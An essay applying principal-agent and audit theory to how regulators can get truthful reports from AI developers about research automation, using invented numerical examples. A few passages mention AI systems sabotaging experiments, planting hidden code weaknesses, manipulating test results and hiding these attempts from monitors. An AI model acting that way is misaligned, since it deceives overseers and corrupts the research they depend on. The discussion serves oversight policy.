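# When regulators can rely on AI developers' own reports of research automation: principal-agent models and the evidence

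## The regulator, the developer and what is reported

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do part of the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. The companies that train the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, now do much of their own work this way. Governments want to know how much of this work is automated, but they mostly have to ask the companies, which take the measurements themselves and may be worse off if they report a high level of automation. Economists have studied similar situations for decades in principal-agent theory, and their models show when an informed party gains more by reporting truthfully than by distorting the truth.

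*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A company automates a little when a researcher asks a model for hypotheses, and a great deal when teams of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, do all four stages. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of an expert workshop, uses a different definition, which covers any use of AI that speeds up AI research. It includes work on better chips but counts only research that makes AI systems more capable, whereas *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also counts safety and security research. A developer that can choose its definition therefore has some control over the figure it reports.

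Toner and colleagues give two reasons why a government would want the figure. As AI systems do more of the research, fewer people understand it well enough to spot errors or sabotage. And if the research speeds up, everyone outside the company has less time to react to the results. In the extreme case, each generation of AI systems builds a better one faster than the last. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, tie that possibility to the returns to research effort, r. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, because new ideas get harder to find. The central estimates they cite lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide uncertainty. Better estimates need data that only the companies have, on how they divide their research spending among people, computing power ("compute") for experiments,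 and compute for running AI systems that do research.

The experts at Toner's workshop disagreed about how likely such an acceleration is. They warned that new data might not settle the disagreement, since each camp interprets evidence through its own assumptions about how AI research works. They still wanted the data, because research could speed up greatly inside a company with few outward signs.

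*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes disclosure as currently voluntary, sporadic and different at each company. Meanwhile, Anthropic reports that AI led 26% of its research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, existing laws either cover internal use of AI poorly or do not name the indicators that companies must report. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to have information about research automation so that they can plan for containment, issue emergency orders or slow development. Those possible uses also give developers a reason to be careful about what they report.

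### What a developer could report

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose fourteen metrics. For each, they judge how easily a company could collect the figure (feasibility) and how much the company or others might mind its release (sensitivity). Five of the metrics bear most directly on reports to a regulator.

| Metric | What the company would report | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
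| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of how they use AI and how much it speeds them up | High | Low |
| Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of all research spending | High | Moderate |
| Distribution of compute | How much compute goes to training, experiments, internal use of models and outside customers | Moderate to high | High |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |
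| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of attempts by AI systems to undermine real research work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

Staff surveys are cheap to run. A company asks its researchers how many hours AI tools save them in a week, or whether the tools could replace a newly hired junior colleague. The answers are subjective, and people may overrate a new tool, then underrate it once they are used to it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk assessment in which Anthropic had relied partly on such a survey. METR found that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, and objected to the sample size and to the granularity and framing of the questions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues list the other four metrics in the table, but not staff surveys, as promising candidates for confidential reporting to governments.

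Capital share is mostly accounting, and an auditor can check it against the company's books. A company that spends $4 billion on research, $3 billion of it on compute, has a capital share of 75%. If AI systems take over work that people used to do, spending should move from salaries to compute and the share should rise. But the share is harder to interpret, because a bigger training run or more expensive chips would also raise it with no change in who does the research. So a developer could report its capital share honestly and still lead a regulator to overestimate or underestimate automation.

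How a company distributes its compute is more informative. If it uses a growing share to run its own models for its own staff, and that share grows faster than the share serving customers, the company is probably automating. Companies already track compute closely to control costs, but they would still have to sort it into categories, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect different companies to sort it differently. If an AI agent designs an experiment, runs it and writes up the result, someone must decide whether that compute belongs under "experiments" or "internal use of models". A developer that wants a low figure can choose "experiments" without reporting a false number, which makes this kind of understatement hard to prove.

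For high-stakes decisions, the proposal is to attach a short survey to the sign-off for each large training run or deployment. The questions might include whether staff adopted an AI system's recommendation without significant change. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that researchers may have reputational reasons to play down the AI's part, so the understatement could begin before management sees the answers.

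Subversion incidents are the hardest of the five to interpret. In these, an AI system tried to sabotage an experiment, plant a hidden weakness in code or manipulate a test result. AI systems may conceal such attempts, so any count is probably too low. A low count might mean that a company's models behave well, or that the company hardly looked for incidents.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that simple measures of quantity, such as the share of code that AI writes, are losing their value because they have little room left to rise, with Anthropic's share already above 90%. They would rather have companies plant flaws in their AI agents' work and report how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues raise a problem that would remain whatever metric is used. If one last human task holds up the whole process, automating it could speed up research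 enormously while the reported figures barely change. Near that point, a small understatement in those figures could hide a large change in the pace of research.

### Private information and truthful reports

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, describes the relation that gives principal-agent theory its name. One party, the agent, makes a choice that affects both itself and another party, the principal. The principal sets the rules of payment in advance, but knows less than the agent does. Arrow's own examples reach well beyond contracts, and in pollution control he casts society as the principal and the polluter as the agent. Here the regulator is the principal and the developer is the agent. (The AI agents at work inside the company are a different thing that happens to share the word.)

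Arrow distinguishes hidden action, where the principal cannot see what the agent does, from hidden information, where the agent knows something the principal does not. A doctor's care is a hidden action because the patient cannot observe it, and a bad outcome may be bad luck. How much of a developer's research AI now does is hidden information, while how attentively the developer reviews its AI agents' work is hidden action. The count of subversion incidents involves both, because it depends on what the AI systems did and how hard the company searched. A regulator needs a truthful report to deal with hidden information. To deal with hidden action, it needs the developer to have a reason to take care, which an honest report of last year's figures does not provide.

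Arrow's example of hidden information comes from planned economies, where factories knew their own capacity and the central planner did not. The factories could have "incentives not to reveal their full potentiality", since modest targets are easier to meet. An AI developer is in much the same position with a regulator. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and that outsiders would struggle to check. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) expect that a company that admits to high autonomy or thin human oversight could attract public or regulatory scrutiny. Both groups are reasoning from incentives, and neither documents a company that understated its automation. Toner and colleagues observe that companies also have some incentive to share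 information selectively to support a story that attracts money, so the same developer may want to look more automated to investors.

A developer shades a report when it gives a figure that differs from the true one in the direction that lightens its burden. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey for that year's economics prize, assumes that people will be truthful only if it is in their interest. On that assumption, a regulator that wants to discourage shading has to make truthful reporting serve the developer's interest. Leonid Hurwicz, one of the three laureates, called a rule incentive-compatible when each participant does best by reporting its private information truthfully, whatever the others do. Later work often requires only that truthful reporting be the best choice on average, given what each participant expects of the others.

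The revelation principle, a result from the 1970s, makes the search for such rules much easier. It shows that whatever a gamed rule can achieve, some rule under which firms report truthfully can achieve too, so the designer need only compare truthful rules. Suppose a regulator sends outside examiners to any developer that reports more than 40% automation, and developers whose true figure is 60% always report 35% to avoid them. The regulator could instead ask for the true figure and promise not to examine developers at 60%. Those developers would then have no reason to lie, and the outcome would be the same for everyone. Any gamed rule can be replaced in this way, with a new rule that asks each firm which kind it is and gives it the result it would have got under the old one. A firm that could gain by posing as another kind under the new rule could already have gained by copying that kind's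 behaviour under the old one, and it chose not to.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the regulator in the example gets honest figures by giving up the examinations, so the developer's report has no consequences. The argument also assumes that the regulator keeps its promise. If a developer reports "60%" and the regulator sends the examiners anyway, the developer will not report that figure again.

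Arrow considers a public utility that cannot tell its keen customers from its lukewarm ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lukewarm customer would pay up to $10 above cost for a small package, while a keen one would pay up to $16 above cost for the small package and $25 above cost for a large one. If the utility marks up the small package by $10 and the large one by $25, the keen customer poses as lukewarm, buys the small package and comes out $6 ahead. To sell the large package, the utility has to cut its markup to $19, which leaves the keen customer the same $6 gain. The $6 is an information rent, which a less informed party gives up to get the truth out of a better informed one. Arrow then shows that the utility gains by making the small package slightly worse, because keen customers then gain less by posing as lukewarm. A heavily automated developer can similarly pose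 as a lightly automated one, and it has more reason to do so if the regulator treats reports of little automation more leniently. Unlike Arrow's utility, however, a regulator can send auditors and punish false reports.

### An invented example

The following example uses invented round numbers to compare rules. A regulator asks each developer for a single figure, the share of its research compute that autonomous AI agents use. This is a self-reported indicator, meaning a figure about risk that the developer measures and reports itself. If the reported share is above 50%, the developer must pause the expansion of its automated research while outside examiners inspect its safeguards. The delay and the examination together cost it $60 million. One developer's true share is 65%. If it reports 45%, it avoids that cost, so its gain from shading its report is G = $60 million.

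If the regulator catches the developer, the developer ends up F = $300 million worse off than if it had not been caught. F includes the fine, the obligations the developer tried to escape, and the customers and reputation it loses. Putting a dollar value on reputation is a simplification. Arrow complained that the theory counted rewards and penalties in money, when many of them are social in real life.

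An audit of a false report finds the shading with probability q = 0.8, so one such audit in five finds nothing wrong. Real audits of AI developers may do worse. In the most extensive independent assessment so far, according to Pistillo and colleagues, the published version left out most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check of how much compute went to safety dropped out of scope midway. That assessment was voluntary, though, and an auditor with legal powers could insist on more. The last symbol, p, is the probability that the regulator audits the developer at all, which the regulator chooses.

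Formal models can show which combinations of p, q, F and G make truthful reporting the better choice for a developer that weighs its gains and losses as the models assume. Laboratory experiments can show whether people respond to audits in that way, though the stakes are small. The record of other industries covers real firms and real money but includes only the shading that somebody caught. AI developers' own published figures show what the developers chose to reveal and, without an outside check, little about what they left out.

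## Audits and penalties that make truthful reports pay

Auditing an AI developer is expensive because the auditors have to trace compute records and work out which jobs AI agents ran on their own. If audits were free, a regulator could check every report and no developer would gain by misreporting. The theory of costly state verification covers such problems, in which one side can learn the other's true situation only by paying for an audit.

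### Which reports to audit

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considered a firm whose project has an uncertain return that outsiders cannot see. Before anyone knows the return, the firm and an investor agree which returns will lead to an audit and how much the investor will receive at each. An audit costs money and always reveals the true return.

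Suppose a contract requires a firm to pay $50 million if it reports a return of $80 million and $70 million if it reports $120 million, with no audit in either case. A firm that made $120 million will report $80 million and keep the extra $20 million. So the payment has to be the same for every return that the auditor does not check. Lacker's *Why Is There Debt?* gives a similar explanation for the fixed repayments on ordinary loans. Borrowers can hide what they have, so lenders cannot make repayment depend closely on it. The firm also needs a reason to call in the auditor when the contract requires an audit, so its payment after an audit plus the cost of the audit must be less than the fixed sum.

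Townsend showed that, under certain assumptions about risk and audit costs, the best contract requires an audit only when the firm's return is below a cut-off. A firm above the cut-off pays a fixed sum, while a firm below it is audited and pays less. Ordinary bonds work like this, with bankruptcy serving as the audit.

Gale and Hellwig (1985) found that the best truthful loan contract is standard debt, in which a borrower who cannot make the fixed repayment hands over everything. Taking everything in a default reduces the number of audits. Suppose a project returns $20 million, $60 million or $100 million with equal probability, and the lender needs $40 million on average. One contract sets the repayment at $70 million and takes $10 million from a borrower who made $20 million, and $40 million from one who made $60 million. The lender averages $40 million, but two of the three returns lead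 to an audit. If the lender takes everything in a default, it can set the repayment at $50 million and still average $40 million, and only the $20 million return leads to an audit.

A borrower pays less by claiming a poor return, so lenders check the borrowers who report one. In the invented example, a developer avoids the pause by reporting 50% or less, so the regulator should check those reports. It doesn't need to audit a developer that reports 65% and accepts the pause, because a false report of 65% would cost that developer $60 million.

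Applied literally, Townsend's contract would make the pause the default. A developer could avoid it only by letting auditors in and showing that its share was 50% or less. This may be more practical for AI than for taxes, because a regulator might receive a handful of low reports a year instead of millions.

### How often to audit

The regulator does not need to audit every low report. If an audit is certain, a firm that hides a high return loses everything, which is far more than is needed to deter the lie. Townsend showed that the parties can therefore lower the probability of an audit a little without tempting anyone to lie, and save money on audits. He called this a major criticism of his own earlier scheme, and conjectured, but did not prove, that audits should become rarer as the reported return rises. Border and Sobel's *Samurai Accountant* (1987) proved a version of that conjecture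 for the case where both sides are indifferent to risk and money is the only incentive. In its best schemes, the probability of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, and people often get a rebate after an audit.

The developer's choice comes down to one inequality. If it reports its true share of 65%, it gains nothing and loses nothing relative to the rules. If it reports 45%, it gains G, and with probability p × q the regulator audits it and finds the shading, which costs it F. Its expected gain from shading is G − p × q × F, so truthful reporting is at least as good when

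p × q × F ≥ G.

With G = $60 million, q = 0.8 and F = $300 million, this becomes p × $240 million ≥ $60 million, so p must be at least 0.25. At exactly 0.25 the developer is indifferent between truthful and false reporting, so a sensible regulator would choose a somewhat higher p. The table gives the minimum p for other values of q and F, with G still at $60 million.

| Loss when auditors find the shading (F) | q = 1 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 |
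|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.60 | 0.75 | impossible | impossible |
| $300 million | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| $600 million | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| $1.2 billion | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The table's "impossible" entries are cases where q × F is less than G, so shading would stay profitable even if the regulator audited every low report. If a developer lowers its figure by filing its agents' compute under "experiments", q may be close to zero, and no realistic fine would make up for that. A clear rule about which compute belongs in which category might do more for truthful reporting than doubling the fine.

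Better audits can also be cheaper overall. With F at $300 million, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the necessary p from 0.40 to 0.25. The regulator saves money as long as each better audit costs less than 1.6 times as much as an old one.

The regulator has to estimate G, since only the developer knows what a pause would cost it. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) derives a minimum audit probability for a single informed party, with a margin for errors in such estimates. The regulator audits often enough that, at the estimated G, a lie loses money by a set amount. Truthful reporting is then still more profitable if the real gain from lying exceeds the estimate by less than that amount. In the example, guarding against a G of $90 million would require p = 0.375. The result holds only if the regulator can commit to its audit rate and collect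 its fines.

Rewarding developers that pass an audit also encourages truthful reports. If the reward is R, the condition becomes p × q × (F + R) ≥ G, because a developer caught shading its report loses the reward as well. A reward of $50 million would lower the minimum p from 0.25 to about 0.21. The reward does not have to be cash, since a year's exemption from some other inspection might be worth as much to the developer. But the regulator has to give the reward to honest developers that it audits, while it rarely has to collect an effective fine.

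The timing of audits can also depend on a developer's past reports. *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance* considers taxpayers who start with low incomes and permanently move to high incomes at a random time. The best policy in this setting is to audit low reports only after they have continued for longer than a certain time. Research automation plausibly follows a similar path, since a developer that has automated more than 50% of its research has little reason to go back to doing the work by hand. If so, a third year of reports just under the threshold deserves more suspicion than the first.

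### Very large fines and very few audits

The condition depends only on the product of p, q and F, so a regulator can audit less if it raises the fine. If F rises tenfold to $3 billion, p can fall from 0.25 to 0.025. Townsend noticed that audits can be as rare as one likes if punishments can be severe enough. Audits cost money and a fine that deters everyone costs nothing, so the cheapest policy seems to be an enormous fine and almost no audits. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, repeat a joke that "hanging with probability zero" is economists' usual advice on crime.

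The argument assumes that only liars pay fines. But Scotchmer and Slemrod (1988) observe that the income a tax auditor would assess is partly a matter of chance, because the tax code is vague in its details and auditors' judgments vary. Compute categories are at least as vague, so an honest developer could easily sort its jobs differently from its auditor and might then be fined.

Suppose auditors wrongly accuse one honest developer in ten. A developer whose true share is 45% reports 45% and faces an audit with probability 0.25, so it has a 1 in 40 chance of being wrongly fined $300 million, an expected loss of $7.5 million. Under the tenfold fine, it has a 1 in 400 chance of losing $3 billion. Its expected loss is the same, but its worst case is ten times worse. A cautious developer might report 51% and accept a pause that its true share does not require. Better audits help honest developers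 because they accuse fewer innocent firms and because a higher q allows a lower p.

Courts may not always impose the penalty. Graetz and colleagues point out that the legislature usually sets the fines, and that the conditions for applying them, such as proof that a taxpayer's understatement was wilful, reflect legal, moral and political limits. If a court would impose the $300 million loss in only one case out of three, the developer's expected loss when auditors find the shading is $100 million, and p has to be 0.75. A judge may well be reluctant to impose a $3 billion penalty over the classification of compute jobs, and then the bigger fine could deter less than the smaller one. Legal caps and a firm's limited assets also limit F.

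The people who write the penalties and the people who run the audits need to work together. McCubbin, in a working paper for the US Treasury, reviewed tax models in which the government commits to a policy and models that treat enforcement as a game, and concluded that both kinds point towards close coordination.

### The temptation to skip audits

All of this assumes that developers believe the audits will happen. Suppose a regulator announces that it will audit 30% of low reports, and every developer believes it and therefore reports truthfully. The regulator then knows that the low reports are true, so it would like to skip the audits, which would cost money and find nothing. Developers can work this out before they report, and then the announcement no longer deters them.

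Graetz and colleagues call such announcements "empty threats" and rule them out. In their income tax model, the taxpayer first reports a high or low income. The US Internal Revenue Service then decides whether to audit, and tries to raise as much revenue as it can after audit costs. Some taxpayers always report truthfully and others lie when it pays. Reinganum and Wilde, in *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion*, stress that the order of events separates tax evasion from other crimes. Taxpayers, unlike burglars, file a report first, and the agency can use it to decide whom to check.

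The IRS would not audit if nobody lied, and every calculating taxpayer would lie if the IRS never audited. In the model's equilibrium, enough taxpayers lie that the average audit of a low report recovers just what it costs, and the IRS audits low reports just often enough that lying and honesty have the same expected payoff.

The developer example works similarly with two more invented numbers. Suppose an audit costs the regulator $4 million, and the regulator values catching a shaded report at $50 million. Since auditors find shading 80% of the time, an audit breaks even when 10% of low reports are false (0.1 × 0.8 × $50 million = $4 million). As a result, 10% of low reports are false, and the regulator audits 25% of all low reports. If half of all developers truly have shares above 50%, about one in nine of that half shades its report.

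If the fine rises so that F doubles, the regulator audits half as often, but 10% of low reports are still false because that percentage depends only on the regulator's own costs and benefits. In the tax model, a bigger fine reduces lying only because the IRS collects the money and so has more reason to audit. Even there, lying disappears only if the fine is infinite. A safety regulator whose fines go to the treasury may not care about the revenue. Cheaper audits would help it more than bigger fines. At $2 million per audit, only 5% of low reports would be false. If an audit cost more than $20 million, the regulator would never find one worthwhile, and every developer that stood to gain by underreporting would do so.

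Graetz and colleagues also found that, in their model, if enough taxpayers are already willing to lie, adding more makes each of them lie less often, and the total number who actually lie stays the same. They warn against basing policy on so simple a model, and I think the warning applies more strongly to a few AI companies than to millions of taxpayers.

Khalil (1991), in *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*, found that a principal, such as a regulator, audits more often when it cannot commit to audits in advance. In Khalil's model, a principal hires an agent whose costs may be high or low, and the agent can claim high costs to get better terms. A principal who can commit to audits gets the truth every time. One who cannot must write a contract that makes catching cheating worth an audit, since otherwise the agent will not believe that audits will happen. But those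 terms also make cheating more profitable, so the principal audits more often and the agent still cheats some of the time.

Khalil mentions an important exception, which is a long relationship in which the principal has a reputation to protect, and gives a regulator as the example. An AI regulator that receives reports every year would be in this position. But a reputation depends on evidence, and developers can't easily check a promise to audit with some probability. A regulator that receives six low reports a year and audits each independently with probability 0.25 will carry out no audits in about 18% of years, even though it is keeping its promise. In those years, developers could not tell it from a regulator that had stopped auditing. A public draw would solve most of this problem, because everyone could see the odds and the names drawn.

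Another solution is to take the decision to audit away from the body that would save money by not auditing. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) showed that a government can do as well as if it could commit fully by giving a manager authority over tax audits and paying that manager according to publicly observable totals. It cannot do as well by keeping the authority and committing itself to the same totals. For AI reports, this suggests a separate audit office with its own budget and an incentive to spend it on audits.

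### Many reports and a limited budget

A regulator that oversees several developers also has to divide its audits among them. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out how to do this when everyone is trying to gain as much as possible by misreporting. One of their examples is a US benefit programme open only to people who report less than $2,000 in countable assets, where the agency can check only some of the reports.

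In Das and colleagues' model, each agent has a private type, numbered from 0 upwards, and claiming a higher type brings a bigger payment. The principal publishes an audit vector, which lists the probability of auditing each possible claim, and keeps to it. An audit always exposes a lie. An honest agent receives the payment for its own type. An agent who falsely claims type k expects the payment for k minus the penalty multiplied by the probability that the claim is audited. Das and colleagues assume that the agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal, so their results describe what a policy guarantees in the worst case. For AI developers the order is reversed, because the lowest automation figure is the most attractive claim.

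The central result is a threshold that separates truthful agents from liars. The threshold is the highest expected payoff that any false claim offers under the given audit vector, and it is the same for every liar. Agents whose honest payment is above it tell the truth. Those whose honest payment is below it all make the false claim, or one of the false claims, with that highest payoff.

Suppose a developer owes $60 million in duties if its automated share of research is above 50%, $20 million if it is between 20% and 50%, and nothing if it is below 20%. A heavily automated developer saves $40 million by claiming the middle band and $60 million by claiming the bottom one. With q × F still at $240 million, the regulator needs to audit claims to the middle band with probability 1/6 and claims to the bottom band with probability 1/4, and never needs to audit the top. If it halves both probabilities,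 the expected penalty for falsely claiming the bottom band falls to $30 million. Developers in the middle band would save only $20 million in duties by making that claim, so they stay honest. Heavily automated developers gain $30 million by claiming the bottom band and $20 million by claiming the middle one, so they all claim to be below 20%. When a regulator audits too little, the first developers to misreport are therefore the ones whose reports it needs most, and they claim the lowest band.

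The principal's payoff can be much lower just below the deterrence threshold than just above it. In a two-type example, Das and colleagues set the payments at 1 and 2 and the penalty for falsely claiming the higher type at 4, so lying pays when the audit probability is under 1/4. Slightly above 1/4, everyone is honest and the principal's payoff is close to 1.875. At exactly 1/4, the agents are indifferent, and in the worst equilibrium they all lie and the payoff drops to 0.25. There is therefore no exact best policy, and the principal has to audit with a probability slightly above 1/4. Das and colleagues give a fast method for getting as close to the best payoff as one likes.

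A fixed audit budget creates a different problem, because each low report is less likely to be audited when more developers lie. Suppose four of eight developers truly have shares of 50% or less, under the original single threshold. If everyone is honest, one audit a year gives each low report a 25% chance of an audit, which is just enough to deter shading. If all eight report low, that chance falls to 12.5% and shading is profitable. Universal honesty and universal shading are then both stable. Das and colleagues calculate the budget above which universal shading cannot persist, which here is eight times 0.25, or two audits. With three audits, each of the eight low reports faces a 37.5% chance and shading loses money. The regulator therefore has to pay for enough auditors to handle a year in which every developer reports low, even if no such year occurs.

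Das and colleagues prove that when each audit has a cost and there is no fixed budget, a regulator that waits for the reports before deciding whom to audit does no better than one that uses the best fixed vector, as long as penalties do not grow proportionally faster than payments. For example, a regulator that expects four low reports could threaten to audit all of them if it gets eight, but this would not improve on the best fixed vector. Under these conditions, a regulator can publish a simple rule in advance without doing worse.

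In their simulations, higher penalties substituted for audits, as in the simple condition. When nearly all agents belonged to the most attractive type, the principal did better by letting the few others lie than by paying for audits. AI could be in a similar situation when only one or two developers have automated most of their research. A regulator that counted only the average accuracy of its reports might then let the most important false report through. Finer categories helped a lot at first, but beyond a moderate number, adding more made little difference, so a form with several bands may work nearly as well as one that asks for an exact percentage.

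Das and colleagues assume a very large number of agents, each too small to affect the odds, along with audits that never miss a lie and a principal that keeps its word. They list small numbers of agents and imperfect audits as open problems, and a regulator of AI developers would face both. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) covers a fixed number of agents and a principal who can audit only some of them, but it also assumes perfect audits. Its best policy combines random audits of agents whose claims pass a cut-off with changes to what the agents receive. A regulator that cannot run enough audits can also narrow the gap between how it treats high and low reports, which makes G smaller.

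## Reports that trigger obligations, and why firms shade them

A regulator can get honest figures by attaching no consequences to them, but then the figures have no effect. A contingent obligation is a duty, such as a pause, that applies only when the reported figure passes a stated level. Because the report now has consequences, the developer has a reason to report a lower figure.

*Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* (Evans, Gilpatric and Liu, 2009) models this trade-off for pollution. Each firm chooses how much to emit and what share of its emissions to report, and pays a tax on every unit it reports. If the regulator audits the firm, the audit finds an uncertain share of its actual emissions, and the firm pays a penalty on any discovered emissions above the amount it reported. The firm raises its report until the tax on one more unit equals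 the penalty it can expect to avoid by reporting that unit.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer whose true automated share is 65%. Suppose it must do extra safety work for each percentage point it reports. The regulator audits a quarter of all developers and charges $8 million for every point it finds above the report, so hiding a point that an audit would certainly find costs the developer $2 million on average. The auditor's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 times the true share.

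| Cost of duties per reported point | Share the developer reports | Total cost of its duties |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 65% | $65 million |
| $1.25 million | 57% | $71 million |
| $1.5 million | 49% | $73 million |
| $1.8 million | 39% | $70 million |
| More than $2 million | 0% | Nothing |

If the regulator raises the duties by half, from $1 million to $1.5 million a point, it loses 16 points of accuracy and gets only $8 million more safety work. Above $2 million a point, the developer does better to report nothing and risk the audit.

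How heavy the duties should be depends on how much the information is worth by itself. If nobody gains from knowing about emissions, Evans and colleagues find that the regulator should set the tax so high that no firm reports, and rely on penalties alone. If a report makes the emissions harmless, perhaps because people can then avoid the polluted water, the best tax is zero and very few audits are enough. Research automation falls between these cases, because a government that knows about it can prepare, but knowing does not make a poorly supervised AI agent any safer.

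### Paying for the truth

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) considers a regulator that sets the price a monopoly, such as a water company, charges without knowing the firm's costs. The regulator bases the price and a subsidy on the cost the firm reports. Baron and Myerson looked for the policy that best serves customers and the firm together while leaving the firm no reason to misreport.

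Armstrong and Sappington's *Toward a Synthesis of Models of Regulatory Policy Design with Limited Information* works through a version with only two possible cost levels. As an invented example, suppose the firm's cost is either $4 or $6 a unit, with equal probability, and customers buy 100 units minus 10 for every dollar of the price. If the regulator simply set the price at the reported cost, a low-cost firm would report $6, sell 40 units and keep $80. To get an honest report of $4, the regulator has to let the firm earn the same $80, called its information rent, through a subsidy.

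Like Arrow's utility, the regulator can reduce the rent by worsening the terms for a firm that reports $6, since a low-cost firm would choose those terms if it lied. If the regulator allows a price of $7 and takes back the extra profit, the firm sells only 30 units, and a low-cost firm would gain only $60 by posing as a high-cost one. But a firm whose cost really is $6 then charges too much, and the lost sales waste $5. If the regulator values a dollar of profit half as much as a dollar in customers' hands, $7 is the best price. The low-cost firm's price stays at $4, because no firm wants to pose as a low-cost one.

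In the running example, a heavily automated developer can avoid the $60 million pause by reporting little automation. Without audits, it will report honestly only if doing so leaves it no worse off. The regulator could pay $60 million to developers that accept the pause, drop the pause, or impose equally expensive duties on developers that report little automation and may not need them, but none of these options is attractive. Audits reduce what the regulator must give up to get honest reports. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) added them to the monopoly problem. In its best policy, the regulator audits firms that report high costs and orders a refund to customers when the true costs turn out to be lower.

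Two features of the monopoly models do not fit AI regulation well. First, most of them let the regulator pay or charge the firm, while an AI regulator usually has no budget for paying developers. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) gives conditions under which the best rule without such payments is a price cap. A price is public, but a cap on automation would still depend on the developer's own figure. Second, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) points out that Baron and Myerson took the firm's costs as fixed. Later models let the firm lower its costs by working harder. Developers likewise choose how much research to automate, so an obligation changes the true figure as well as the reported one.

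### Lighter treatment for those who report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked why many laws treat people more gently if they report their own violations. In their model, the authority examines a fraction of people, fines the violators it finds, and can offer a smaller, certain fine to anyone who reports a violation. A violator reports if the smaller fine is no more than the probability of being examined times the full fine. Malik (1993) independently analysed self-reporting by polluters.

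Suppose the AI regulator can audit only one low report in five, so p = 0.2. A developer that shades its report then expects to lose 0.2 × 0.8 × $300 million = $48 million. It will report honestly if the resulting obligations cost up to $48 million, but it will shade its report to avoid the $60 million pause. If the pause lasts ten weeks at $6 million a week, the regulator can get honest reports by cutting it to eight weeks.

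Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning shows that the eight-week rule weakens deterrence very little, if at all, even though it appears to give heavily automated developers $12 million. Under the ten-week rule, those developers would shade their reports and expect to lose $48 million anyway. The regulator would catch only 16% of them and the rest would not pause, whereas all of them pause under the eight-week rule.

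Their argument treats the sanction as a payment, but a pause also gives examiners time to inspect the safeguards. If they need ten weeks, eight may be useless. The regulator would then have to raise p to 0.25 or add $12 million to the cost of a false report, for example by requiring every developer that reports 50% or less to undergo a short examination that costs the developer $12 million. A false report would then cost $12 million plus the expected $48 million, the same as the ten-week pause. Developers with little automation would also pay for the examination, just as the high-cost firm's customers pay in the monopoly example.

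Kaplow and Shavell found two main advantages in treating people who confess leniently. The authority does not have to examine them, and people who dislike risk pay a known amount instead of facing a gamble. Self-reporting saves even more examinations when examinations sometimes give the wrong answer, because the authority would otherwise have to examine more people to deter the same number of violations. When the degree of harm varies, the best policy in their model is to examine people who report no harm at the highest rate and never examine those who report the most harm. The main drawback is that the authority has to process every confession.

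In the model everybody reports truthfully, which does not happen in practice, and Kaplow and Shavell suggest why. The discount for reporting is often too small, given how unlikely the authority is to find out. Some people underestimate the risk of being caught or do not know that they have broken a rule. A firm might not realise that a chemical it uses is on the regulated list, and a developer might not know how many jobs its agents ran unattended.

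Other developers have good reason to think they will get away with shading their reports. If one developer's records are so tangled that an audit would find its shading only 40% of the time, it expects to lose $24 million by shading, so it will shade its report rather than accept a $48 million obligation. The regulator could get that developer's true figure by lowering the obligation to $24 million for everyone, but it would give up half of what it could have required of the others.

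### Reports that nobody can check

If the regulator has no auditors and a false report carries no penalty, a report is what economists call cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when an informed sender and the receiver who acts on the message want somewhat different actions, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in one of the proofs, and the theorem stands.

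Suppose a regulator thinks any automated share from 0% to 100% is equally likely and sets duties according to its best estimate. The developer wants that estimate to be 10 percentage points below the truth. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer at 75% would report 65%, so the regulator cannot rely on them. The developer can credibly report only whether its share is above or below 70%. The regulator then estimates 85% if the developer says "above" and 35% if it says "below". A developer at 75% would like an estimate of 65%, which is closer to 85% than to 35%, so it truthfully says "above".

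The closer the two sides' aims are, the finer the ranges can be. If the developer wants the estimate to be only 5 points too low, its report can distinguish three ranges, with boundaries near 53% and 87%. If it wants the estimate to be 25 or more points too low, the report carries no information. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk describe the two extremes, where a sender who shares the receiver's aims can reveal everything and one with directly opposed aims conveys nothing useful.

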